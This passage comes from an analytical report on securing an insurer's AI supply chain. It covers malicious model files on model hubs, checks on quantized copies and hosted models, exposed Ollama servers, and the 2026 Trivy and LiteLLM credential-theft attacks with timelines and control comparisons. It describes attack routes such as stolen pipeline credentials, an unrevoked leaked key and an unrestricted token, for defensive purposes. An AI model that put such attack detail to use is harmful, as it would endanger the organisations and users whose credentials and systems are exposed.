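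Some of these references are harmless. The model that appears most often in the code, with 976 references, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. A model's name in a file also doesn't prove that anyone runs the file. Nguyen and colleagues therefore examined 1,156 Python files more closely, excluding test files. They found 553 places where the code loads a flagged model in a way that could trigger the reported threat. In 533 of these, the threat was code in the model file. Of those 533, 272 used a loading function with no protection against such code, and 261 used one that had a protection but left it off or didn't specify it.

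That last group probably includes some safe cases. PyTorch's restricted loader has been on by default since version 2.6, according to Kellas and colleagues, so code that doesn't mention the setting is protected on that version or later and exposed on earlier ones. A reviewer therefore needs to know which version of PyTorch is installed to tell whether such code is dangerous.

The study shows that flagged models remain in use, but not that developers ignored a warning. It compares a list of flagged models with the code that mentions them, without checking whether the flag or the code came first. A developer may have added a model before it was flagged and never heard about the flag. For ordinary software packages, tools such as Dependabot alert developers when a flaw is found in a package they already use. Nguyen and colleagues say that equivalent tools for models are missing or immature,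 so the warning stays on the model's own page. An organisation with a searchable AIBOM could search it for flagged models.

### How many models are malicious

A flag also does not prove that a model is harmful. The 16,977 models Protect AI flagged are roughly 1% of the 1.4 million repositories it had scanned by April 2025. In the experiments described earlier, the company's open-source scanner, ModelScan, wrongly flagged about 5% or 6% of harmless pickle files. Those files are harder to judge than most, so the error rate across the whole hub is probably lower, but false alarms could still make up a large share of the flagged models.

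Qin and colleagues collected popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found 8,859 files with a valid result from Hugging Face's pickle scan. The scan had marked 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. The researchers classed all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless when they later used these files to test other scanners.

Confirmed attacks are much rarer than flags. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a February 2024 disclosure of about 100 Hugging Face models that ran an attacker's code on any machine that loaded them. Kellas and colleagues mention a later study that found the rate of malicious model uploads rose fivefold in one year. Even 500 such models would be about one in 5,000 of those on the hub today. Most users would never encounter one at that rate, but that rate is a poor guide to the risk for an organisation that an attacker has targeted.

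Some models come with code in files separate from the weights. A new design may need its own Python program to tell the computer how to use the weights, and a user has to set an option called "trust remote code" before the program will run. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The share was 4.65% on ModelScope and 3.20% on OpenCSG, two other model hubs.

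Siddiq and colleagues traced which Python files could run when somebody loads a model, then scanned those files for mistakes and malware. A tool that looks for risky programming habits flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings were uses of a debugging statement, a low-risk habit. A malware scanner reported matches in 7% of these repositories, and more than four fifths of the matches were to the signature of a 3D drawing file format. The researchers saw no clear evidence of malware in the results.

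The first tool reported 3,803 places on Hugging Face where the custom code downloads further files without adequate safeguards, such as a fixed version. This is one of the lesser findings, but it matters more for the choice between audits and continuous checks, because code that an auditor finds harmless in March could fetch something different in June. The insurer can avoid this by storing approved copies of all the files and blocking the model's machine from the internet.

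### File formats, counted by model and by download

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about how many models use safe formats. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) reported from a census of 1.86 million Hugging Face models that 6.6% of those released with weights used safetensors. Kellas and colleagues, in the study that introduced the PickleBall loader, reported that 44.9% of popular repositories contained a pickle file in March 2025. If only 6.6% of models used safetensors, one might expect far more than 44.9% to use pickle.

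The studies differ mainly in what they counted. Laufer and colleagues weighted every model equally, so a student's abandoned experiment counted as much as a model with a million downloads a month. Kellas and colleagues included only repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, of which there were 16,661 in the last month of their study. If a hub had 1,000 models and the 66 in safetensors included the 50 that nearly everyone downloads, most downloads could be safe even though 93% of the models were not.

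A model may also use neither format, and a repository may offer both, so one figure can't be derived from the other. The 6.6% is less certain because Laufer and colleagues mention it in one sentence of an appendix without explaining how they identified the format. Wu and colleagues found safetensors slightly more common among the most downloaded models than among the rest, which fits the explanation.

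Kellas and colleagues found that repositories with pickle files accounted for about 2.1 billion downloads a month. About 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and the other 400 million or so were from repositories with only pickle files. A repository's download count doesn't show which file a user's software opened, so the 2.1 billion overstates how often people loaded a pickle file.

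In the most recent study, Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. They tested doubtful files instead of relying on file names. The difference from the earlier study's 44.9% does not measure a one-year decline in pickle use, because that study included popular models of any age and this one included only new models. Both findings can be true if developers have mostly stopped publishing in pickle while users keep downloading old models. Some of the new pickle files came from large companies, including one from OpenAI with 7.2 million downloads a month.

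For someone about to load a model, the only format that matters is the one their software will open. An organisation writing a policy needs to know how many useful models a ban on pickle would exclude, and the count of popular models is a better guide to this than the census. If the insurer chooses among recent popular models, the ban would exclude at most about 9%, and fewer if some of those repositories also offer a safe copy. Older models would cause more trouble. Switching on PyTorch's restricted loader would not fully solve this, since Kellas and colleagues found that it refused to load at least one model in 15.4% of the popular pickle-only repositories they sampled.

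### Signatures and converted copies

Much less is known about how many models are signed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) noted that Hugging Face let authors sign their changes to a repository but had no stated policy on signing. Some publishers have since begun to sign whole models. NVIDIA says it signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF, the industry body behind the model-signing specification, has worked with Google's Kaggle hub on a prototype that automatically signs models as authors upload them.

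There seems to be no published count of signed models on Hugging Face for 2026. Such a count would not show how often signatures are verified, and a signature protects users only if someone verifies it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) says that publishers do sign models but that enforcement when a server downloads a model "remains manual". Similarly, in the code that Nguyen and colleagues examined, none of the recurring patterns for loading flagged models included a hash or signature check.

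Signatures have another gap, which affects people who run models on their own computers. They usually download a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. GGUF is the common format for these copies. A company may sign its original weights, but its signature doesn't cover a quantized copy, which a third party often makes. The third party can sign the copy too, but that signature doesn't show that the copy matches the original.

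Quantization involves no training, so outsiders could check it by repeating it if they had a record of everything needed to make the same file again, bit for bit. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) looked for such records in the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026. Two contained no usable file, and none of the other 198 had a complete record. The format has no field for the compiler and processor that produced the file, and no publisher had written these details on the model's page. By comparison, independent rebuilders can reproduce more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux.

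Liu and Tsai chose four repositories that disclosed more than most and tried to rebuild their files. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in the most popular quantized form. They then added two missing details: a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, a list of how strongly to compress each part. With these, seven of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. The initial failure reflects incomplete records, and most of the files are probably reproducible in principle.

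When two copies of a model don't match exactly, tampering is hard to distinguish from rounding differences. Untampered copies made on different machines differ slightly, and in Liu and Tsai's tests, an attacker who spread small changes evenly could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights without being detected. In a model with 7 billion weights, that would be 14 million. Their statistical test also missed a targeted change to one part of the model.

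Publishers could fix this by changing one compiler setting, which made the output identical on all the machines that Liu and Tsai tried, with almost no loss of quality. Until publishers do this and record their settings, the insurer is better off downloading the original weights, verifying their signature and making its own quantized copy. This takes some computing time but removes an unknown third party from the chain.

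### Hosted models that change

A customer of a hosted model has no file to hash and can only study the model's answers. The best-known attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%.

In the first version of the paper, every number in the prime-number test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, also tried non-prime numbers and concluded that the models were mostly guessing and that the update had changed their usual guess. Chen and colleagues then added non-prime numbers to their test, which produced the 84% and 51% scores. A model would score about 51% by giving the same answer every time.

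Critics were therefore right that the test gave little evidence of whether GPT-4 had become less capable. But a change in a model's behavior can harm a customer as much as a loss of ability. If the insurer's software relied on the model to answer "refer to a person" in doubtful cases, and an update made the model answer "approve" instead, the insurer would have a serious problem even if the model had become better at mathematics.

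OpenAI offered both dated versions through its API at the time, which is how the researchers could compare them. Customers who asked only for "gpt-4" got whichever version OpenAI preferred at that point. Cesarano and Monperrus, who use this case to illustrate changes that customers can't reverse, go too far in saying that there was no version selector. Where a provider offers dated versions, the insurer should name one in every request and start testing the replacement when the provider announces a withdrawal date.

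A dated model name doesn't prove which model produced an answer. A host might serve a quantized copy to save money, or misconfigure the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for detecting such changes and applies it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of them differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights.

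Their test compares two collections of answers to the same prompts, one from the service and one from a trusted copy. It needs a measure of how similar two answers are, such as the share of positions at which they have the same character. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is then:

MMD² = (average similarity within collection A) + (average similarity within collection B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

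If both collections come from the same model, an answer from A should resemble one from B about as much as it resembles another from A, so the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 and 0.62 within the two collections and 0.55 between them, the result is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12.

To judge whether 0.12 is large, the tester randomly shuffles the answers to each prompt between the two collections and recalculates the statistic, perhaps 1,000 times. If only three of the shuffled results are as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the method detected various kinds of altered model with a median success rate of 77.4%, so it can miss a real change in one test and detect it in the next.

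The insurer could run the test every week as follows:

1. It chooses 25 prompts that resemble its real requests and fixes all the settings, such as the maximum length of an answer.
2. For an open-weight model, it collects reference answers from a verified copy on its own machines. For a closed model, it saves answers from the service on the day it approves the model.
3. Each week it sends every prompt 10 times, mixed in with ordinary requests so that the host can't easily treat them differently.
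4. It calculates the statistic and raises an alert if chance would produce so large a value less than 1% of the time.
5. After an alert, it repeats the test with new answers. If the difference persists, it runs its full set of baseline claims and asks the host what changed.

The 1% threshold would cause about one false alarm every two years, while a daily test with a 5% threshold would cause about 18 a year. For a closed model, the method can detect a change after approval but cannot establish whether the provider was serving the stated model to begin with.

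Unintentional differences between hosts can still affect a model's performance. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on questions from a mathematics competition. Several hosts scored 93.3%, while Microsoft's Azure scored 80%. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure was running an older version of the serving software, which ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. Comparing hosts on the same questions revealed a problem that a certificate or signature for the model would not have revealed, because the weights were the same.

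### Exposed servers and shared machines

The programs that serve models can be open to outsiders even when the model is sound. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, doesn't ask for a password and by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. If someone changes one setting so that colleagues can use it, and no firewall blocks outside traffic, anyone on the internet can send it requests.

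In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 such Ollama machines in 130 countries. Nearly half offered models that could call outside tools, so a stranger might be able to do more than use up computing time. The count covers about ten months, and many of the machines were on home connections, so the number reachable on any one day would have been much lower. It also doesn't measure how many were misused.

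The insurer can scan its own internet addresses from outside every day at little cost, instead of waiting for a yearly audit. A scan of known addresses won't find a server that a data scientist started in a personal cloud account, so the insurer also needs to check its cloud bills and expense claims.

Customers who rent GPUs also depend on the barrier between them and other customers on the same machine. In July 2025 the security company Wiz described a flaw it named NVIDIAScape in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which lets containers use a GPU. While setting up a container, the toolkit ran a helper program with full rights over the host machine. The helper accepted settings from the container image, including one that made it load extra code. An attacker with a three-line build file could therefore put malicious code in an image, point the setting at it and take control of the host.

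On a machine that several customers shared, the attacker could then have read or changed the other customers' models and data. If the provider had given each customer a separate virtual machine, the attacker would have gained control only of their own virtual machine. NVIDIA released a fixed version, which the insurer could install on its own servers and on rented machines where it managed the software. For a managed service, the insurer would have had to ask whether the provider had installed the fix and whether customers shared a host.

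## The Trivy and LiteLLM attacks of 2026

Incident reports can show how an attacker gets from one weakness to the next, which a count of flagged models or open servers doesn't. Detailed reports exist for two attacks in 2026. In March, attackers hid malicious code in Trivy, a free scanner that checks software for known flaws. The code stole credentials from organisations that ran Trivy, including the European Commission and the company behind the AI gateway LiteLLM. In October, an unidentified attacker made LiteLLM's release pipeline publish malware.

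LiteLLM was an attractive target both times because it was popular and, as a gateway, held many keys. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a Mozilla.ai article, puts LiteLLM's downloads in March at more than 95 million a month.

### How a scanner opened the Commission's cloud account

Many organisations run Trivy inside their pipelines to check every build. The same pipelines often hold credentials for cloud accounts and for publishing software. CERT-EU (2026), the cyber security service for EU institutions, cites Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, as saying that the attackers' tools ran inside pipelines, collected secrets and sent them out. Aqua attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

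The Commission received the compromised version through its normal software updates. On 19 March the attackers obtained one of its AWS keys, which had management rights over other Commission AWS accounts. The same day they ran a tool that searches for further secrets. They also created a new access key for an existing user, so cancelling only the stolen key would have left them with a working one.

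On 24 March, the Commission's security staff received alerts that pointed to misuse of Amazon's programming interfaces, a possible account takeover and unusually heavy network traffic. The next day, staff secured the stolen key and disabled the new ones. The exposure therefore lasted about six days, five of them before the first alert.

The attackers took about 91.7 GB of compressed data (340 GB uncompressed), which the extortion group ShinyHunters published on 28 March. The data came from the websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service, 42 of them inside the Commission and at least 29 in other EU bodies. It included names, email addresses and nearly 52,000 files of outgoing email. Most of the emails were automated notices with little content, but some may quote what members of the public had written.

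The breach is relevant to the software in an AI supply chain because the insurer's training pipeline could easily run the same scanner and hold the same kind of key. It is not evidence about models or training data, since the compromised system hosted public websites rather than an AI workload.

CERT-EU has "high confidence" that the attackers got in through Trivy, based on the timing, the kind of credentials they targeted, and the Commission's use of the compromised version during those days. This evidence is circumstantial but persuasive. Investigators found no sign that the attackers had moved into the Commission's other accounts, although the stolen key could have allowed it.

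### The malicious LiteLLM releases of March

LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy too. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, an account by the company's chief executive and its technology chief, list three contributing causes:

- The pipeline did not fix the version of Trivy, so it could fetch a compromised one.
- It kept long-lived credentials for publishing releases in environment variables, which are settings that a running program can read.
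- All its steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read credentials that only the publishing step needed.

On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM to PyPI, then 1.82.8 soon afterwards. The uploads bypassed the company's release process, and the public source code stayed clean. According to LiteLLM, PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes.

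Customers who ran the official Docker image (a ready-made container image of the gateway) were not affected, because that image pinned its components to specific versions. Others could be affected without having chosen LiteLLM, which warned that tools such as AI agent frameworks might have pulled in the package as a dependency.

The number of victims is uncertain. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), a series of updates from the SANS Internet Storm Center, relayed an early count by Google's security company Mandiant of more than 1,000 online software environments affected across the whole campaign. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the LiteLLM releases alone may have exposed credentials from over 2,500 organisations. The malware could have read these credentials, but the attackers may never have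 used most of them.

### Reviews and repairs between the attacks

LiteLLM stopped publishing releases and brought in Mandiant to examine its build and publishing chain. It resumed on 30 March with version 1.83.0, after what Hartman calls Mandiant's forensic audit. The company had also downloaded earlier releases, scanned them for signs of the malware and compared them with the matching source code. A second firm, Veria Labs, independently reviewed the last 20 versions.

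Veria Labs then audited the gateway itself. Its audit and reports from independent researchers identified several flaws, which LiteLLM fixed in version 1.83.0. The worst let an attacker bypass the login on gateways that used a particular optional sign-in method. Point-in-time reviews are good at finding flaws like these, which no list of known flaws could have included because nobody had found them yet.

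LiteLLM also rebuilt its release process to address the causes it had identified. Security scans and tests now ran in isolated environments. Releases came from a separate repository, which made the publishing credentials harder to reach, and publishing to PyPI no longer used a long-lived credential. The company began signing its Docker images and made their version labels permanent, so that nobody could point an existing label at a different image. It had also promised a quarantine period for its own dependencies. At a second town hall in April, the two executives said the move to isolated environments had begun and described its status.

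LiteLLM's security certifications also came into question. According to TechInformed, the company stated in March on its page for business customers that it held SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification. Digital Today, citing a TechCrunch report of 30 March, wrote that LiteLLM had twice hired the start-up Delve to obtain certification. Delve was accused of generating fake data and using auditors whose reviews were only a formality. Its founder denied the allegations and offered customers free re-audits.

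Delve said that it did not conduct audits and that only independent licensed auditors issued the final reports, which would make an outside auditor responsible for the opinions in LiteLLM's reports. LiteLLM still dropped Delve within a week of the attack. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that the company would seek both certificates again with independent auditors and Vanta, another compliance firm. LiteLLM later reported in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that it had completed the SOC 2 part.

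The allegations against Delve, even if all true, would not explain the March attack. Suppliers write their own list of controls, so an honest auditor could have given a clean SOC 2 opinion on a company that did not pin its scanner to a fixed version. The forensic review was much more relevant because its investigators examined the pipeline the attackers had used, but it could only cover the company as it stood in the spring.

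### A leaked key and an over-powerful token

On 27 May, 58 days after releases resumed, LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to its Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents write code and propose it as changes on GitHub. In the company's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026) say that staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and identified the exposed keys that needed revoking, but never revoked the master key.

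The platform needed a credential to propose changes, so engineers had given it an unrestricted token from the account that owned the company's GitHub organisation. On 10 October, an attacker used the leaked key to enter the platform and stole the token. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but that safeguard did not apply to this kind of token.

The attacker then added automated jobs to internal repositories that collected whatever credentials the pipelines could read, including tokens belonging to two engineers. In a report for the security company Socket, Zanki independently found that secret-stealing jobs had run in LiteLLM's repository 11 days before the release (*New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack*, 2026).

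The attacker tried to change LiteLLM's separate release repository so that it would fetch the package from a malicious repository, but at first could not get the required approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and made the change.

A release also needed a second kind of approval, which normally came from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, staff had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it.

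The unlimited token, rather than the relaxed rule, probably made the attack possible. Jensen and Wang point out that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule without help. They think the attacker used separate identities to avoid leaving conspicuous entries in the logs. If so, the relaxed rule made the attack harder to notice.

### From publication to the first use of stolen credentials

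LiteLLM's genuine pipeline published the malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, gives the exact times the release began on PyPI and Docker, and the company's account gives the times of discovery and removal.

| Date or time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM publishes the master key by accident |
| 10 October | The attacker uses it and takes the owner's GitHub token |
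| Week of the release | LiteLLM relaxes its approval rule |
| 21 October, 11:39 | The malicious package appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious Docker images appear |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the release |
| 13:23 | The package is no longer available on PyPI |
| 13:41 | Socket publishes a warning |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the Docker images |
| About 16:10 | The attacker is testing stolen AWS credentials |

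In October, the infected package was available for an hour and 44 minutes, and the infected Docker images for over two and a half hours. The official images, which had been the safe choice in March, took longer to remove because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the labels "latest" and "main-stable" also pointed to infected images. Only the private release for enterprise customers was unaffected.

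Singh (2026) explains in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that the malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM. It also contacted the attacker every hour and could download more code. Installing a clean version on top was therefore not enough. Users had to delete the malicious files first, then revoke every credential the machine could reach, including the provider keys in the gateway's database.

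Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the cloud security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. This figure doesn't measure the number of victims, since one pipeline may download a package many times in a morning and security companies download packages to inspect them. At March's rate, developers would have downloaded LiteLLM about 229,000 times in an hour and 44 minutes. If October was similar, roughly four in five downloads were of other versions, probably largely because users had pinned an older one.

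Within about four and a half hours of the upload, Wiz saw attempts to use stolen AWS credentials to find out which AI models the accounts could reach. Criminals use such accounts to run AI services at the owner's expense. When Martin wrote, five days after the attack, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the October release.

Given these times, the insurer's limits look too long. It allowed four hours to read a warning about a model and another hour to search its AIBOMs. If the insurer had first heard of the attack from Socket at 13:41, it could have kept to both limits and still been reading the warning when the attacker began testing credentials. For a warning about stolen credentials, it would have to revoke the credentials before investigating, so whoever is on duty at night needs permission to revoke them.

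### Which controls would have changed the outcome

A LiteLLM customer could apply the scans, fixed versions, signature checks and quarantine periods in the table. The other four controls are for the organisation that the attackers broke into. "Documented" means that an incident report describes the effect. "Inferred" means that the effect is a judgement based on the reported times and causes, and nobody observed it.

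| Control | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | Might have prevented it, if auditors had asked which credentials the scanner could read (inferred) | Might have prevented it, if the audit had fallen between the leak and 10 October (inferred) |
| Daily scan | Usually missed the release while it was online; could have shortened the time until a customer found an installed copy (inferred) | The same (inferred) |
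| Fixed versions | Prevented it for users of the official Docker image (documented) | Prevented it for customers who stayed on an earlier version (documented) |
| Signature check | Missed it, because LiteLLM had not yet begun signing its images (inferred) | Missed it, because the genuine pipeline signed the release (documented) |
| Quarantine period | One day would have prevented it (inferred) | One day would have prevented it (inferred) |
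| Narrow credentials | Would have prevented the LiteLLM releases and limited the Commission's exposure (inferred) | Would have prevented this route (inferred) |
| Behavioural alert | Shortened the Commission's breach but did not stop the theft (documented) | Could have prevented the release, with 11 days to act (inferred) |
| Revocation | Ended the attackers' access at the Commission (documented) | Would have prevented this route, if LiteLLM had revoked the key before 10 October (inferred) |

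Pinning software to a fixed version has the best evidence behind it, since users who did so escaped the attacks. But it also carries a risk, since the April flaw in LiteLLM's login check endangered customers who stayed on an old version. Pinning also had to cover every machine, because a single test machine that installed "latest" on the morning of the attack could have exposed keys that the insurer's other gateways used.

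The one-day quarantine follows directly from the removal times, and it is consistent with the larger set of attacks, in which waiting a day kept out most malicious releases. It is harder to say whether a wait would have kept the compromised Trivy out of the Commission's systems, because that depends on how long the bad release stayed available and how the update tool measured its age. CERT-EU advises identifying pipeline components by a full hash rather than a label, because someone can move a label to different code.

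Signatures failed in October because they proved only that the release came from LiteLLM's pipeline, which it did. LiteLLM changed its signing key after the attack and moved in November to short-lived keys tied to an identity. Short-lived keys make a stolen key less dangerous, but they would not have stopped an attacker who controlled the pipeline.

Comparing the malicious package with LiteLLM's public source code might have exposed the attack. Singh made this comparison and found an extra line in the package's build settings that copied in the malicious files. No public commit contained that line. The version label was also wrong, since the source code labelled 1.107.0 listed its version as 1.108.0.

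Anyone could have run this comparison within minutes of the release. But genuine LiteLLM releases also differed slightly from their source, with small edits in four of the same files. A gate that refused every mismatch would have blocked those releases too, and staff would soon have learned to approve mismatches without investigating them. LiteLLM could make the check practical by publishing packages that match their source exactly. It had planned after March to add signed build records. If such a record had named the repository the pipeline fetched the code from, a customer who checked that name might have noticed the malicious repository.

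The leaked key lay unused for 136 days, from 27 May to 10 October. A yearly audit at a random time would have had roughly a 37% chance of falling in that period, while quarterly audits would have been certain to. The relaxed approval rule was in place for only a few days before the attack, so a yearly audit would have had about a 1% chance of coinciding with it. Even at the right time, auditors would also have had to examine an experimental system that might well have been outside their scope.

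A monitoring system can recognise strange jobs in internal repositories and an owner switching off the restrictions on a release repository, which makes behavioural alerts the most appealing entry in the October column. But LiteLLM's engineers were changing their own release rules that same week, so an alert about another change by the owner's account could have looked like part of that work unless somebody telephoned the owner to ask.

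### When the security tool is the way in

A security scanner is an unusually good place for an attacker to hide malicious code. Developers give it the access it needs to check their code and images, and they run it on every build. They also want it up to date, since an old version can miss new flaws, so they are less likely to delay its updates than those of an ordinary package. An organisation that scans hourly instead of yearly runs the scanner thousands of times more often, and each run could start a malicious version.

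Organisations can respond to the March attack without giving up scanning. Trivy could steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials because it ran where it could read them, but a scanner doesn't need them. The insurer could run its scanners on a separate machine that receives a copy of the code, holds no credentials and can contact only a short list of addresses. A malicious scanner there couldn't steal credentials, though it could still leak the code or report that a dangerous package was safe.

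Updates need similar care. Where a scanner allows it, the insurer can pin the program's version and let only its list of known flaws update every day, since the list contains no executable code. New versions of the program would go through the admission gate like any other package. CERT-EU recommends both verifying updates to pipeline tools and keeping those tools up to date, and an organisation can do both only if someone is assigned to check each update promptly.

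The same problem affects tools that watch a running system. On 18 March, days before the first attack, LiteLLM reported a fault in how its gateway recorded the activity of guardrails, the filters that check requests and answers. In some configurations, the gateway copied each request in full, including the user's secret key, into spending logs and performance records. No attacker caused this, but anyone who could read those records could read the keys. An organisation that collects such logs from three locations into one store, as the insurer does, would have copied the keys there too.

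After March, LiteLLM added a scanner to its pipeline that checks for leaked credentials and components without fixed versions. This was a sensible response to what had gone wrong, but it also gave the company another outside program to pin to a fixed version, isolate and inventory. The Agent Platform had a comparable history. This automation tool held the company's most powerful credential because that was the easiest way to make it work.

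### Two readings of the same events

Supporters of continuous management can find much evidence in the LiteLLM case. Outside specialists examined the company in the spring, and it rebuilt its release process using their findings and those of its own staff. Within two months it had leaked a key that nobody revoked, and by October it had loosened the approval rule. The reviews from March and April were accurate when written, but a customer who still relied on them in October would have had a partly outdated picture of the company. LiteLLM acknowledged that its hardening after March had not prevented the October attack.

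The case also supports auditors, because the unlimited token was a standing weakness, not a sudden change. A reviewer who asked what an intruder could do from the Agent Platform would have found it in an afternoon, while a scanner that checked packages for known flaws would have missed it. LiteLLM turned to outside experts again after October. Trail of Bits, a security research firm, reviewed its code and proposed repairs, and the company expected to need three to four weeks to publish all the fixes. This single review found or confirmed a lot to fix, even though the company had spent the year working on the software's security.

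Advocates of continuous management also have to explain why the attackers got in through continuous tools. LiteLLM used Trivy in its ongoing checks, and the Commission received its compromised copy by following the standard security advice to install updates. A company that had audited its software once a year with a scanner on a disconnected laptop would have avoided the March theft, though it would have had many other problems.

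In May, LiteLLM's staff failed to revoke a leaked key that they had found quickly and knew they had to revoke. More frequent scanning would have told them nothing new, so the incident is a weak argument for buying another scanner. A programme that tracked each exposed key until somebody had confirmed that it no longer worked would have caught the omission within days, as would an auditor who tried each key on the list of exposed keys. The incident is a strong argument for "continuous" management in the fullest sense, in which a named person is responsible for the work until it is finished.

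Of the controls in the table, only narrow credentials would have blocked the known route into LiteLLM both times without relying on someone to notice the attack. An auditor can check them well on a single visit because they are a matter of design. But the token shows how credentials stop being narrow over time. Someone sets up an experiment with whatever credential is at hand and means to replace it later. A daily list of tokens with owner rights would probably have been short enough for a person to read.

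### Attacks that leave no report

Incident reports record failures, so nobody can use these cases to calculate how often each continuous or audit control works. An organisation whose quarantine period kept out LiteLLM 1.107.0 had no incident and most likely wrote no report. The same goes for an organisation whose auditor found an unlimited token in April and had it replaced.

Notices about narrowly avoided attacks are rare and can be misleading. In May, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including the official package of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM told its users that it was unaffected. Its gateway contacts Mistral's models directly and had never used the package, so the attack did not test any of LiteLLM's controls.

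Early reports are also unreliable about causes. In its first updates in October, LiteLLM believed that the attacker had found the GitHub token in the logs of an internal gateway that was open to the internet, and the Korean forum summary repeated this. Later the same day, LiteLLM reported in its full account that the attacker had used the leaked key to take the token from the Agent Platform. An insurer acting on the first version would have spent time checking gateway logs. The explanation for the March attack also changed, from the suspected theft of one maintainer's PyPI account to the compromised scanner.

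Even the final accounts come from organisations with an interest in how the attacks are described. LiteLLM sells a gateway and has reasons to present the attacker as skilled and the problem as solved, although its admission about the key was unflattering enough to be credible. Socket, Wiz and SafeDep sell tools that detect such attacks. The best reason to trust the reported times is that these three companies' timelines closely match LiteLLM's.

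Hindsight affects the table most. Everybody now knows which token an auditor needed to question, but in April it would have been one credential among perhaps hundreds, in an experimental project that few customers had heard of. The judgements marked as inferred show that a control could have interrupted the attack at a particular point. No report of a successful attack can establish whether a busy team would have applied that control there on that day.

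## Surveys of organisations and figures on the cost of breaches

Few organisations publish accounts of a breach as detailed as LiteLLM's. Many more will answer an interviewer in confidence, so surveys can cover hundreds of breaches that were never publicly reported. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts one such survey each year, and IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes it. IBM also sells the kinds of security products that the study links to lower breach costs.

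IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, a record and 12% more than the year before. The report covers 602 organisations around the world that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026.

### How the study prices a breach

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) draws on 3,470 interviews that Ponemon's researchers held at 600 organisations with people such as chief executives, finance managers and security staff. They asked about the cost of detecting and investigating the breach, notifying people, responding afterwards (including legal costs and fines), and losing business. Interviewees marked a position on a number line for each cost, which kept exact figures confidential.

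Lost business made up $1.38 million of the $4.44 million average cost of a breach in 2025. It is probably the least certain part of that cost, because it includes an estimate of how many customers left or never came.

IBM's study leaves out very small and very large breaches. The breaches in the 2025 edition each exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records, and IBM warns against using its cost per record to estimate the cost of a breach of millions of records. If the insurer has two million customers, the study's average cost is a poor guide to what its worst breach could cost.

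Ponemon recruits organisations by judgement, not at random, so IBM says margins of error can't be applied to the results. IBM also believes the sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes, and it didn't test whether those that declined to take part were different. Each edition uses a new sample, so some of the rise from $4.44 million to $4.99 million may come from a different mix of companies.

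The study covers only organisations that had a breach, which is its most important limit for the insurer. It can suggest which breaches cost more, but not how likely a breach is or which controls prevent one.

### Data in several environments

In the 2025 edition, breaches of data held across several types of environment cost $5.05 million on average and took 276 days to identify and contain. Breaches of data held only on premises cost $4.01 million and took 217 days. The difference looks like good evidence that hybrid systems are harder to protect.

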